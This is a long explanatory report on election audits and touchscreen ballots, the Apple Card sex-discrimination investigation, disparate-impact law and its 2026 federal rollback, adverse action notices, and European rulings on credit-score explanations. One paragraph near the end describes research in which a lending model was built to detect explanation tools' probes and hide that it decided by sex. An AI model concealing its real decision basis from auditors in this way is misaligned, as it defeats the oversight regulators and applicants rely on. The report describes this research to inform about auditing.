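Another weakness of Ohio's audit is its timing. It starts after the county has certified its result and can finish as late as the 60th day after the election, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *Post election day activities*. If the audit finds an error, the board must amend the result, but the public then learns that the official winner has lost, as it did in Lucas County. In Colorado, the auditors must finish their report before the deadline for the canvass, according to a 2021 summary by NASS, the association of state secretaries of state. That schedule gives officials more work in the busiest weeks after an election.

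Colorado requires a risk-limiting audit in every county after each major election. Rhode Island, Virginia and Nevada have similar laws. Going into 2026, only about half a dozen states required such audits, with the exact number depending on whether one includes states where election officials have ordered them without a specific law. Many other states check a fixed share of their ballots or machines.

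An audit is manageable even in a large county. WOUB reported that in Franklin County, which includes Columbus, six teams of four people expected to need three days to audit the 2024 election.

### Ballots that a machine has marked

All these checks rely on the paper showing what the voter wanted, which is reasonable to assume when voters fill in the ballot with a pen. Many American voters instead choose candidates on a touchscreen, which prints a paper ballot for them to put into a scanner. If the touchscreen prints the wrong name and the voter doesn't notice, the scanner and the auditors will both count the wrong name. For audits, Ohio law treats the paper records printed by some voting machines as ballots, so the state's audits have the same weakness.

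Voters can read the printed ballot before they cast it, but many do not. Richard DeMillo, Robert Kadel and Marilyn Marks watched voters at a polling place in Tennessee for *What Voters Are Asked to Verify Affects Ballot Verification* (2018). Almost half did not look at the printed ballot. The others looked for about four seconds on average, which is too short to check a ballot with many races.

For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Matthew Bernhard, Allison McDonald and colleagues held a mock election in Michigan with 241 participants. They altered real voting machines so that every printed ballot contained one wrong vote. Without prompting, only 40 percent of participants looked over their ballots, and 6.6 percent told a poll worker that something was wrong.

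People may be more careful in a real election, where their vote counts, although the voters in Tennessee were not. Philip Kortum, Michael Byrne and Julie Whitmore found in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (2020) that most people didn't examine the printed ballot, but most of those who did noticed a changed vote. That is encouraging, since it is easier to get people to check their ballots than to make them better at spotting errors. In the Michigan experiment, more people checked their ballots and reported errors when poll workers reminded them to look or when they carried a written list of their choices. The Michigan researchers still doubted that these measures would be enough in a close race.

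A small calculation supports their doubt. Suppose 50,000 people vote by touchscreen and the correct result is a win by 500 votes. A rigged program would need to change 251 votes to reverse it. If 6.6 percent of the affected voters complain, poll workers will receive about 17 complaints, or one for every 3,000 voters. The workers would probably attribute these to voters' own mistakes, and the voters could not prove otherwise, because nobody else saw what they had touched on the screen.

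Andrew Appel, Richard DeMillo and Philip Stark argue in *Ballot-Marking Devices Cannot Ensure the Will of the Voters* (2020) that this is the worst part of the problem. Even if officials believed the 17 complaints, they could not tell which other ballots were wrong, so no audit or recount could restore the true result. As in Sarasota, they would have to either accept a doubtful result or hold a new election. A system in which everyone votes on such machines therefore does not meet Rivest and Wack's stronger definition, however carefully officials audit the paper.

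Touchscreens help people who cannot mark a ballot by hand, and the ballots they print have no stray marks or glitter. Appel and his co-authors therefore want to keep the machines for people who need them, but have most voters use a pen. If only 2,500 of the 50,000 voters used a touchscreen, a program would have to change a tenth of their ballots to reverse the result. At the same rate of complaints, one in 150 of these voters would report an error, which poll workers would be much more likely to notice. But the rate might well be lower, because blind voters, who are among those who most need the machines, cannot read the printed ballot without help or another device.

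## The Apple Card investigation: testing a lending model for discrimination

Election auditors can check a count against the ballots, but no such record shows how much credit an applicant deserved. People who suspect a lender of discrimination therefore have to compare applicants with one another, and the result can depend on how they make the comparison.

On 7 November 2019 David Heinemeier Hansson, a software entrepreneur, complained on Twitter about the Apple Card, a credit card that Apple and Goldman Sachs had launched that August. He and his wife filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally own property together, yet his credit limit was twenty times hers. A customer service agent could not explain why. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his limit was ten times his wife's, although they had no separate accounts or assets. He added, in a tweet that PaymentsJournal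 quotes: "Hard to get to a human for a correction though".

Goldman Sachs, which made the credit decisions, looked at both wives' files again and within days raised their limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that made new cardholders wait six months before appealing. The New York State Department of Financial Services, the bank's state regulator, then investigated and found no unlawful discrimination against women (*Report on Apple Card Investigation*, 2021).

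### What the regulator tested

The department looked for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means a lender deliberately treats people differently because of a protected trait such as sex or race. Disparate impact means a neutral rule harms one protected group more than others without sufficient justification.

Investigators read several thousand pages of records and found no policy of giving women lower credit limits and no sign that the bank judged women by a different standard. For everyone who had complained to the department, the bank could name the factors behind its decision, such as income, debt, missed payments and credit score.

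The department looked for disparate impact by analysing data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who applied between the launch and the first complaints. It used regression, a statistical method that can estimate whether sex makes a difference among people who are otherwise alike. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes.

Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit records. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several cards and a credit line while the other had a single card. Apple Card holders also could not add a spouse as an authorised user, so each spouse had to apply separately.

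The tweets were weak evidence of discrimination. A husband whose wife had the higher limit had no reason to post about it, and with hundreds of thousands of applicants in New York alone, even a fair model would have given many husbands much higher limits than their wives, as happened with the Hanssons.

The department did criticise how the bank dealt with its customers. US law required the bank to give reasons only when it refused credit, so it did not have to explain a surprisingly low limit. The bank had rushed to meet a launch date and seemed unprepared for customers who were puzzled by their terms. It could explain individual decisions to a regulator, but its agent could not explain one to Hansson.

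Apple's website now describes the data used in the credit decisions. In June 2020 the companies also started a programme that tells some refused applicants how to qualify, for example by paying down debt. By the time of the department's report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had got a card.

The department did not say why the bank, after reviewing two women's files again, raised their credit limits to exactly their husbands' level. If the original limits followed the bank's policy, as the other decisions the department examined appeared to, the bank made an exception for two women with well-known husbands.

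### How equal treatment can hide a gap

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a card. The lender's model doesn't receive their sex. It approves 90 percent of people with a long credit history and 30 percent with a short one. Half of the men have a long history but only a fifth of the women do, because more household loans are in the husband's name.

| | Long history | Approved | Short history | Approved | Approved in total |
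|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 450 | 500 | 150 | 600 (60%) |
| Women | 200 | 180 | 800 | 240 | 420 (42%) |

The women's approval rate divided by the men's is 42 ÷ 60, or 0.70. But a regression that compares people with the same credit history will find no difference between the sexes.

That regression would be a useful test of a human credit manager, who might notice that an applicant is a woman and mark her down. A model that doesn't receive her sex can't do this directly. If analysts hold all the model's inputs equal, men and women will get the same results, whatever the inputs are. Similar treatment of equivalent applicants is therefore good evidence against disparate treatment but much weaker evidence against disparate impact.

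The department did not publish the approval rates for men and women or the factors it held equal, and it did not report approvals and credit limits separately. Its specialists routinely look for disparate impact, so they may have done more than the published summary describes, but outsiders cannot check their conclusion.

A ratio of 0.70 doesn't prove unlawful discrimination either, since a lender may have good reasons to consider credit history. American employment guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, and analysts often apply that threshold to credit, though it has no legal force there.

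### Why removing sex from the inputs is not enough

In the example, credit history is a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected trait. Kroll and colleagues also mention postcodes, which can reveal race, and time in a job, which is shorter on average for women if some leave to have children. A lender can't simply delete all such inputs, because many also carry legitimate information. For example, a postcode may reflect local policies that affect a loan.

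A learned model can use a combination of inputs as a proxy for sex, even if each input reveals only a little about sex and no one chose the combination.

Removing sex from a model's inputs can even make the model less fair. A short credit history may suggest risk in an applicant whom other lenders have turned down, but mean very little for a wife whose husband took out all the couple's credit in his name. A model given applicants' sex might learn this difference. Without that information, it applies an average to both applicants and underrates the wife's creditworthiness. Kroll and colleagues therefore warn that a strict ban on using protected traits may be undesirable, though American law generally forbids lenders to use them.

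A model's training records can also be unfair. The New York department cites payday loans, which are small, expensive loans that are more common in neighbourhoods with few banks. Payday lenders rarely tell credit bureaus when a customer repays, but unpaid loans often appear in credit reports. A model trained on these reports therefore has data on many unpaid payday loans but few repaid ones.

### Whose intent counts

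Kroll and colleagues ask how to judge the intent of software. Software has no motive, so the question has to be about the intent of the people who chose its inputs, its training data and the outcome it predicts.

A prejudiced developer could deny women credit by choosing an input because it tracks sex, or by skewing the training data, and then present the result as an accident. Kroll and colleagues call this masking. The finished model may be identical to one that an honest developer built carelessly, so investigators could not tell from its code whether the discrimination was deliberate, but they might be able to tell from emails, design documents and records of rejected versions.

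A lender's intent is harder to determine if the lender discovers that an input harms women but keeps using it because it is profitable. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory purpose means acting "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. That was a constitutional case, but if courts apply the same standard to credit, a lender could know that an input harms women and still not intend the harm.

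A finding of disparate impact depends on what a rule does, whether the lender needs it, and whether another rule would serve as well with less harm. It does not depend on the lender's motive.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Suppose the lender from the example builds a second model that also considers whether applicants have paid their rent and electricity bills on time. Some people with short credit histories turn out to be reliable payers, and many of them are women. Each model approves 1,020 people, 5 percent of whom default.

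| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Men approved, out of 1,000 | 600 | 551 |
| Women approved, out of 1,000 | 420 | 469 |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Borrowers who default | 51 | 51 |

The second model is a less discriminatory alternative. It does the lender's job equally well, so the lender can no longer say that it needs the first one. To find such a model, a lender can proceed like this:

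1. It sets aside some past loans to use only for testing.
2. It trains many versions of the model. Some leave out or replace an input, while others include a penalty in training for a large gap between men and women.
3. It measures each version's accuracy on the loans it set aside, and its approval rates for men and women.
4. Among the versions that are accurate enough, it picks the one with the smallest gap.

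The lender uses data on sex to compare the versions, but the model it chooses doesn't take sex as an input. This search is fairly easy with machine learning, because a computer can train hundreds of versions, and versions with nearly the same accuracy often approve different people. Changing the habits of a hundred loan officers would take much longer.

People can disagree about what counts as accurate enough. If 56 borrowers defaulted under the second model, five more than under the first, and each default cost the lender $2,000, the lender would lose $10,000 more with the second model. The test under the old federal rule was whether a less harmful method could reasonably serve the lender's need "as well". A lender could argue that a model that loses $10,000 more does not meet that test, and an applicant could answer that a difference of five defaults may be chance.

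The model's accuracy is also uncertain for people the lender used to refuse. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a system can learn more if some of its decisions are random. A lender could give low credit limits to a small random sample of borderline applicants and see whether they repay.

The search can also fail. For some months Goldman Sachs offered applicants with little or no credit history a second chance if they let it see their past purchases from Apple. It capped credit on these accounts at $2,500 and ended the programme after concluding that the data did not make its predictions more accurate.

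### Why lenders often cannot run the test

To calculate a ratio, a lender has to know which applicants are women. Mortgage lenders must ask for applicants' sex and race, but federal rules generally forbid card issuers from asking. The ban keeps lenders from misusing the answers but also makes unintended discrimination harder to find.

In 2010, Congress ordered lenders to collect data on applications from small businesses, including whether women or minorities own the business. Under a 2026 CFPB rule, lenders have until 1 January 2028 to comply, more than seventeen years after the law passed.

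Analysts usually fill the gap by guessing sex from first names, and race from surnames and addresses. Wrong guesses make a disparity look smaller than it is. If an analyst mislabels 10 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women in the example, the people labelled as men have an approval rate of 58.2 percent and those labelled as women 43.8 percent. The ratio then appears to be 0.75 instead of 0.70. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, it appears to be 0.84, which would pass the employment regulators' old test.

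Lenders may also fear that an applicant's lawyer will obtain the results of a discrimination test. In 1996 Congress gave lenders some protection for testing themselves, but the regulation implementing that law covers only tests that produce new information, such as sending in people who pose as customers. It doesn't cover analyzing existing loan files, which is the usual way to test a model.

### The change in federal law

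Before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, credit managers relied on intuition, and women typically needed a man to co-sign. The Act barred lenders from discriminating on the basis of sex or marital status, and in 1976 Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and other traits. From 1977, Regulation B, issued under the Act, recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact.

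On 13 November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes Regulation B, proposed to remove the test. The president had ordered agencies in April 2025 to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It adopted the proposal unchanged in its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April. The rule took effect on 21 July.

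Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for the effects test. Neutral criteria are still unlawful if they serve as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people with a protected trait. A lender therefore breaks the rule if it picks an input in order to exclude women, but the new text doesn't prohibit the result if a training procedure finds the same proxy and nobody at the lender intended it.

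Two lawsuits challenge the change. The National Fair Housing Alliance, another non-profit and two companies sued in Washington on 27 May, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). One company does statistical analysis for lenders and the other develops software, so they may have a commercial interest in lenders continuing to test. Consumer Finance Monitor later reported that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and that the last brief is due on 12 January 2027.

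The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the other case in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them. The plaintiffs also object to other parts of the rule, including new limits on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The rule stays in force unless a court sets it aside.

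It doesn't affect every loan or every law. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so mortgage applicants can still use that statute. Some states also have their own rules. New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule, but the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards decisions based on race (Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

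Massachusetts has already used state law against a lending model. In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had not tested its models for disparate impact. A college's default rate is some evidence of a loan's risk, but using it means judging applicants partly by whether other students repaid their loans. Because the company settled, no court decided whether using the rate was justified.

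### The arguments about the change

The bureau relies mainly on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which only forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" a trait. The Fair Housing Act has a phrase about making housing unavailable, which describes an effect, and the Supreme Court gave that phrase "central importance" in its 2015 ruling.

Opponents reply that the same ruling allowed disparate-impact claims under a section on housing loans that lacks that phrase and closely resembles the credit law. The bureau answers that the housing section comes with an exemption for appraisers, which would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were unlawful.

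Opponents have stronger evidence about what Congress wanted. In a 1976 report, a Senate committee wrote that courts could "look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and cited the employment case that established disparate impact. The bureau believes a committee report cannot outweigh the text of the law.

The opponents also rely on the Act's punitive damages clause, but this argument is less convincing than it first appears. The clause makes damages depend partly on how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations can be unintentional. But a lender can also break the Act by accidentally failing to send a required notice, so the clause would have a purpose even if the Act did not cover disparate impact.

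Few appeals courts have examined whether the Act covers disparate impact. By the bureau's count, two assumed that it does without deciding the point, and two held that it does, with little analysis. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, the Supreme Court may well side with the bureau. That forecast is reasonable, given how much weight the current court puts on a statute's text.

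The bureau's policy concern is that lenders who fear liability will consider race when they design their rules, which may be unconstitutional. In the example, the second model approves 49 more women and 49 fewer men, and the lender chose it partly for that reason. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows the legal risk of such a choice. The Supreme Court ruled for firefighters who sued after New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because too few Black candidates had passed.

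But the firefighters had already prepared for and taken the exam. A lender that compares models before anyone applies takes nothing from a particular person, and every applicant faces the same rule. Kroll and colleagues conclude from *Ricci* that institutions should design against discrimination from the start. Opponents of the change add that lending, unlike college admission, doesn't have a fixed number of places. If the 49 women are good risks, the lender may be able to approve both them and the 49 men.

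Lenders also complain of uncertainty. America's Credit Unions' *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers* argues that the effects test discouraged new and inclusive credit programmes. According to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), the bureau expects lenders to save money but had no data to estimate how much, and it conceded that some consumers may face greater barriers to credit.

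The objection most relevant to software is that intent is especially hard to prove when a model decides. The bureau replied that using proxies to discriminate intentionally remains unlawful, that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers, and that any remaining gap is Congress's choice. This reply addresses developers who intend to discriminate, but applicants still have no federal remedy against a model like the first one in the example, even when an equally profitable model would have treated women better.

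### Is software easier to inspect than a person?

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that software can make discrimination easier to detect. A human decision-maker may hide a prejudice or be unaware of it, and nobody can rerun the decision with only the applicant's sex changed. Investigators can change one input to a model and see how the output changes. They can also separately examine the outcome developers chose to predict, the inputs they gave the model and the data they trained it on.

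To test the claim, investigators would need the training data, the code that trained the model, the inputs that developers considered and rejected, and every version of the model that was in use, with dates. They would also need applicants' data and at least an estimate of each applicant's sex or race. With only the finished model, they could measure a gap between groups but would struggle to find out whether the developers had a better option.

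The Apple Card case partly supports the argument. The department could examine hundreds of thousands of decisions, and the bank could name the factors behind each decision the department asked about. Investigators would have learned less from the credit managers of the 1960s. The department has also recently examined other lenders and found staff with too much discretion over loan applications, a problem that a fixed model reduces.

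But the department, as a regulator, can demand a bank's files, while Hansson knew only two credit limits, which the agent he spoke to couldn't explain. The department did not publish enough for researchers to check its regression. Cryptographic proofs might one day let a lender show outsiders that a secret model ignores sex, but they would not reveal whether other variables act as proxies for sex unless they also covered the model's results.

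The new federal rule may also discourage lenders from testing their models for disparities. Some lenders asked the bureau to confirm that they may continue estimating applicants' race and sex for such tests, but it declined to add that guidance to the regulation. If a lender compares two models and keeps the one it found to have the larger disparity, a plaintiff could cite the record of that comparison as evidence of intent. Where no state law or housing law applies, a cautious lawyer might now advise against running the comparison, to avoid creating that record.

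## The right to reasons for a refused loan: US notices and two European rulings

In the United States, a refused loan applicant can find out why the lender turned her down, even though she cannot analyze the lender's files statistically. Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976 to require lenders to give reasons. The Senate committee that reported on the change thought the requirement would support the ban on discrimination. It also wanted applicants to learn how to improve their credit and to be able to correct a lender's mistakes.

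### What a US lender has to write

A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must send the reasons or offer to supply them on request. It must send the same notice, called an adverse action notice, when it closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses a request for a higher limit. David Heinemeier Hansson's wife had no right to an explanation of her low Apple Card limit, but she would have had that right if the bank had refused a request to raise it.

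The reasons must be specific and must be the main ones. A lender can't just write that the applicant's score was too low or that she did not meet its internal standards. The official commentary on the regulation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires lenders to name the factors they scored, even if an applicant would not see how a factor relates to repaying a loan. Its example is the age of her car. If a person made the decision, the reasons must be ones that person actually considered. If the applicant passed the software's check but a loan officer then refused her, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment.

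Lenders still need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. A letter may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant had lived at the address too briefly. The regulation does not set a number of reasons, although the commentary says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

One of the sample letters in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* is a checklist of 23 reasons, such as "temporary residence" and "bankruptcy", plus a box for "other". A lender may not tick the nearest box if its real reason is missing from the list. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would mislead an applicant who had good references from a finance company.

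### The guidance on complex models, and its withdrawal

Some lenders use models so complex that their own staff cannot say accurately why an applicant was refused. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that a lender may not use such a model if it then cannot give specific and accurate reasons. A lender cannot defend itself by saying that it does not understand its own method. Some lenders use separate software to explain a decision after the model has made it. The CFPB pointed out that these explanations only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to check them, which may be impossible with some models.

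The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with the checklist. The bureau thought that a lender whose model refused an applicant because of her profession would probably break the law by ticking "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", even if the lender reasoned that her profession predicts her future income. It also thought that a lender who cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped could probably not just write "purchasing history", and might have to name the type of shop or goods.

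Neither circular is in force, because the CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents (*Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal*, 2025). The bureau had decided to issue guidance only where necessary and where it would reduce the burden on companies, and it described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". It said that many of its guidance documents had gone beyond the law, but it did not identify a mistake in either circular.

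The circulars were never binding, and the rules they relied on still stand. The Act requires specific reasons, Appendix C forbids lenders to tick the closest listed reason when it isn't the real one, and the commentary requires them to disclose a factor even if the applicant may not see why it matters. According to the CFPB, the 2026 amendments to Regulation B concerned disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes. One of the sample letters lists "type of occupation" among its reasons, which supports the withdrawn advice about professions.

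Vague letters are therefore as unlawful after the withdrawal as they were in 2023, and state attorneys general and applicants can still sue lenders who send them. But the bureau announced in the same notice that it would cut its own enforcement to what statutes require, so a vague letter is now probably less likely to cost a lender money.

### One applicant, two main reasons

Even a lender that wants to give the true reason has to choose a comparison first. Suppose it gives applicants points for their income, the share of their card limits they use, and the length of their credit history. An applicant needs 115 points and gets 90.

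| | Income | Card use | Length of history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 30 | 40 | 20 | 90 |
| Average of borderline approved applicants | 45 | 48 | 24 | 117 |
| Her shortfall against them | 15 | 8 | 4 | 27 |
| Average of all applicants | 32 | 45 | 29 | 106 |
| Her shortfall against them | 2 | 5 | 9 | 16 |

The applicant falls furthest behind on income when she is compared with people who only just got a loan. If she is compared with everyone who applied, she falls furthest behind on length of credit history and income ranks last, even though her file, the points and the decision are the same.

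The CFPB commentary allows either comparison, with no preference between them. It also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of one of the two. This is a loose requirement, because the two comparisons can produce opposite rankings. The sample letter for scored applications lists the reasons an applicant did badly "compared with other applicants", but doesn't identify which applicants she was compared with.

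A lender that uses three factors can list them all, and little harm is done. If its model has fifty inputs, the lender will usually name only about four. Two lenders with identical models could then send the same person letters with no reason in common, and both letters would comply with the commentary.

The comparison with borderline applicants shows an applicant how she differs from people who just qualified, so it seems more useful to someone who wants a loan. But it doesn't show her the easiest way to qualify. Suppose the lender gives the maximum 65 points for card use to people who owe almost nothing on their cards. If she paid off her cards, she would gain 25 points and reach 115 without earning more or waiting for her credit history to lengthen, yet both methods rank card use second.

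A lender could also pick the comparison method that keeps an embarrassing factor off its letters, and the commentary doesn't require it to tell applicants which method it used. As in the redesigned visa lottery, the lender could publish a commitment to its method before seeing any applications, so a regulator could later check that the letters followed it.

### When the inputs of a model interact

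In the points table, each factor adds the same amount whatever the others are, so it at least makes sense to ask how many points she lost because of her income. In many machine-learned models, the effect of one input depends on the values of others. Suppose a model predicts these chances of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 10 percent.

| | Long history | Short history |
|---|---|---|
| Low card use | 5% | 6% |
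| High card use | 7% | 20% |

An applicant with a short credit history and high card use has a predicted risk of 20 percent, 15 points more than the safest group. If we start from that group and change credit history first, history adds one point and card use adds 14. If we change card use first, card use adds two points and history adds 13. Either factor can appear to account for most of the increase, depending on the order.

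A common way to settle this is with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each input's effect over all possible orders. Here it gives 7 points to history and 8 to card use, which add up to 15 and include each input's share of the interaction. With thirty inputs there are about 2.7 × 10³² orders, so programs estimate the average from a sample.

The applicant still doesn't learn the most useful fact, which is that either change alone would get her the loan. Her risk would fall to 6 percent if she reduced her card use, or to 7 percent if she had a longer history. A letter that lists both factors is accurate, but she may well conclude that she has to fix both. The real reason was the combination, and the sample checklist has no box for combinations, though a lender could describe one under "other".

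Shapley values also need a starting point. The example used the safest customers, but the lender could use the average applicant or those only just approved, as with the points table. Although the mathematics is more elaborate, the lender still has to make the choice that reversed the order of income and history.

### How far explanation methods agree

Other methods give slightly different information. LIME makes many altered copies of an applicant's data, runs them through the model, and fits a simple points table to the results. Others measure how much the prediction changes when an input changes a little.

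Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six such methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), using German loan records among other data. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most and in what order. They also found that people who use these methods at work tend to resolve the conflicts by rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they know best. The methods measure different things, so they can disagree without any of them being faulty. A lender's choice of software can therefore determine which reasons an applicant reads in her letter.

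Explanation tools did somewhat better in tests designed for lending. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), a study by the research organisation FinRegLab and academics at Stanford, examined tools from several companies. Some reliably identified inputs that drove a model's refusals, while others did less well. A lender can therefore find a good tool by testing several, but it can't assume that the one it has bought is good.

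*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, proves that, for fairly flexible models, a family of methods that includes Shapley values can do no better than guessing at some practical questions, such as what an applicant should change to get a different result. The researchers recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For the applicant above, any lender could do this by entering a lower card balance and checking whether the decision changed.

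A dishonest lender could exploit these methods. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a model that decided German loan applications by sex. LIME and SHAP, a program for Shapley values, feed a model altered copies of an application. These copies are often unrealistic, for instance because they combine facts that rarely go together. Their model detected such copies and decided them by a harmless factor, so the explanations tended to point to that factor. A regulator who looked only at the explanations could have missed the discrimination, but one who changed only the sex on real applications would have found it quickly.

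### SCHUFA: when a credit score is itself a decision

Under European law, a refused applicant's rights can depend on whether software alone made the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Companies may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

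A lender refused a loan to a German woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA, a credit agency, sent it a negative assessment. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to reveal which facts it had used and how much each counted, saying these were trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

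This defence resembles the one the British Home Office used for its visa tool. If the bank made the decision, SCHUFA did not have to explain to OQ how it calculated her score. The bank might have to, but banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates scores. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She sued, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the score itself counted as an automated decision.

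In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU examined the three conditions in Article 22 of the GDPR and held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the result of a calculation.
2. Software must have made it alone. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score.
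3. It must seriously affect the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The judges also relied on the purpose of Article 22. If a score were treated as only a preparatory step, companies could avoid the rule by having one firm calculate the score and another formally make the decision. The judges added that Article 22 is a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody has complained.

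The reasoning is convincing on those facts, but it makes SCHUFA's duties depend on what its customers do. A score is a decision if a bank refuses 97 of 100 people with a low score, but the same score may not be one if another bank looks at their payslips and refuses 60. The judges did not set a threshold. By this test, a red grade from the British visa tool would probably not have been a decision, because officers at Croydon granted nearly half of the red applications. A green grade is a closer case, since they granted 96 percent of those, but few green applicants have a refusal to challenge.

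SCHUFA responded to the judgment by saying that most of its customers considered its scores important but not usually decisive on their own. That contradicts the Wiesbaden court's finding, and the customers had an obvious interest in saying it. A lender can also make the claim true by having an employee look at each refusal. If the employee almost always agrees with the score, as the experiments on human review suggest some would, the applicant gains little, and the agency may avoid being covered by Article 22.

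### What changed in Germany

A credit agency usually has neither a contract with the people it scores nor their explicit consent, so it needs a law that authorises scoring. Germany's data protection act had a section on scores, but it regulated their use and not their calculation. The Wiesbaden court doubted that the section was enough to authorise scoring, and the CJEU left that court to decide. If it was not enough, SCHUFA had no legal basis for scores that lenders relied on heavily.

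In February 2024, the German government proposed a new section that would have authorised scoring but banned the use of home addresses and social network data, among other things. The Bundestag had not passed the bill when its term ended early, in 2025.

In 2025 SCHUFA also announced a simpler score with twelve criteria, whose points consumers would be able to look up and add. Such a score is much easier to explain than a model whose inputs interact. People could see how many points each fact was worth and choose their own comparison instead of accepting the lender's.

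The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, also lets borrowers ask for a clear explanation and a human review whenever the lender's assessment of them involves automated processing. Unlike Article 22, which the European Commission has proposed to reword, the directive applies even when a person takes part in the decision. Lenders will therefore find it harder to avoid explaining a refusal by having an employee sign off on it.

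### A refusal over ten euros a month

The second case concerned how much a company has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract that cost €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had assessed her automatically and found her not creditworthy enough. But the score she later obtained was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

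Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency went to court and argued that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told CK. It lost in October 2019. The court found that CK could not understand how the agency had arrived at her score, because it had told her little more than that certain social and demographic data received "equal weighting".

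CK then tried to enforce the judgment. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for this, decided that the agency had already done enough, although it had provided nothing new. She sued again. The Vienna administrative court appointed an expert, who drew up a list of what the agency should disclose, according to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025):

- the personal data that went into her score, such as date of birth, address and sex;
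- the mathematical formula;
- the value the agency had given her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different people get the same value, for example an age band.

The expert also wanted a list of other people's scores, calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. She could have used it to check whether the explanation was true. The Vienna court thought she needed this check, and it had reason to, since she was refused despite a good score.

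On 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles by which the agency had used her data to reach this particular result. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, and enable her to contest the decision. The judges did not think a company could meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. They suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

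This is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues advise, and for most applicants it is better than a formula or a list of factors. In the points table example, the lender would write that the applicant would have got the loan if she had paid off her cards. She can't check this claim, though an expert with the formula could. The judges were right that a formula explains little to most people, but the Vienna court wanted it mainly to find out whether the agency was telling the truth.

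The judges' answer on trade secrets partly solves this problem. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the comparison scores on the expert's list. Lawyers Week's *CJEU C-203/22 Dun & Bradstreet Austria* reports that Austrian law had generally denied access wherever it would endanger a trade secret, and that the judges held the GDPR doesn't permit such a blanket rule. Austrian courts must now weigh the interests in each case.

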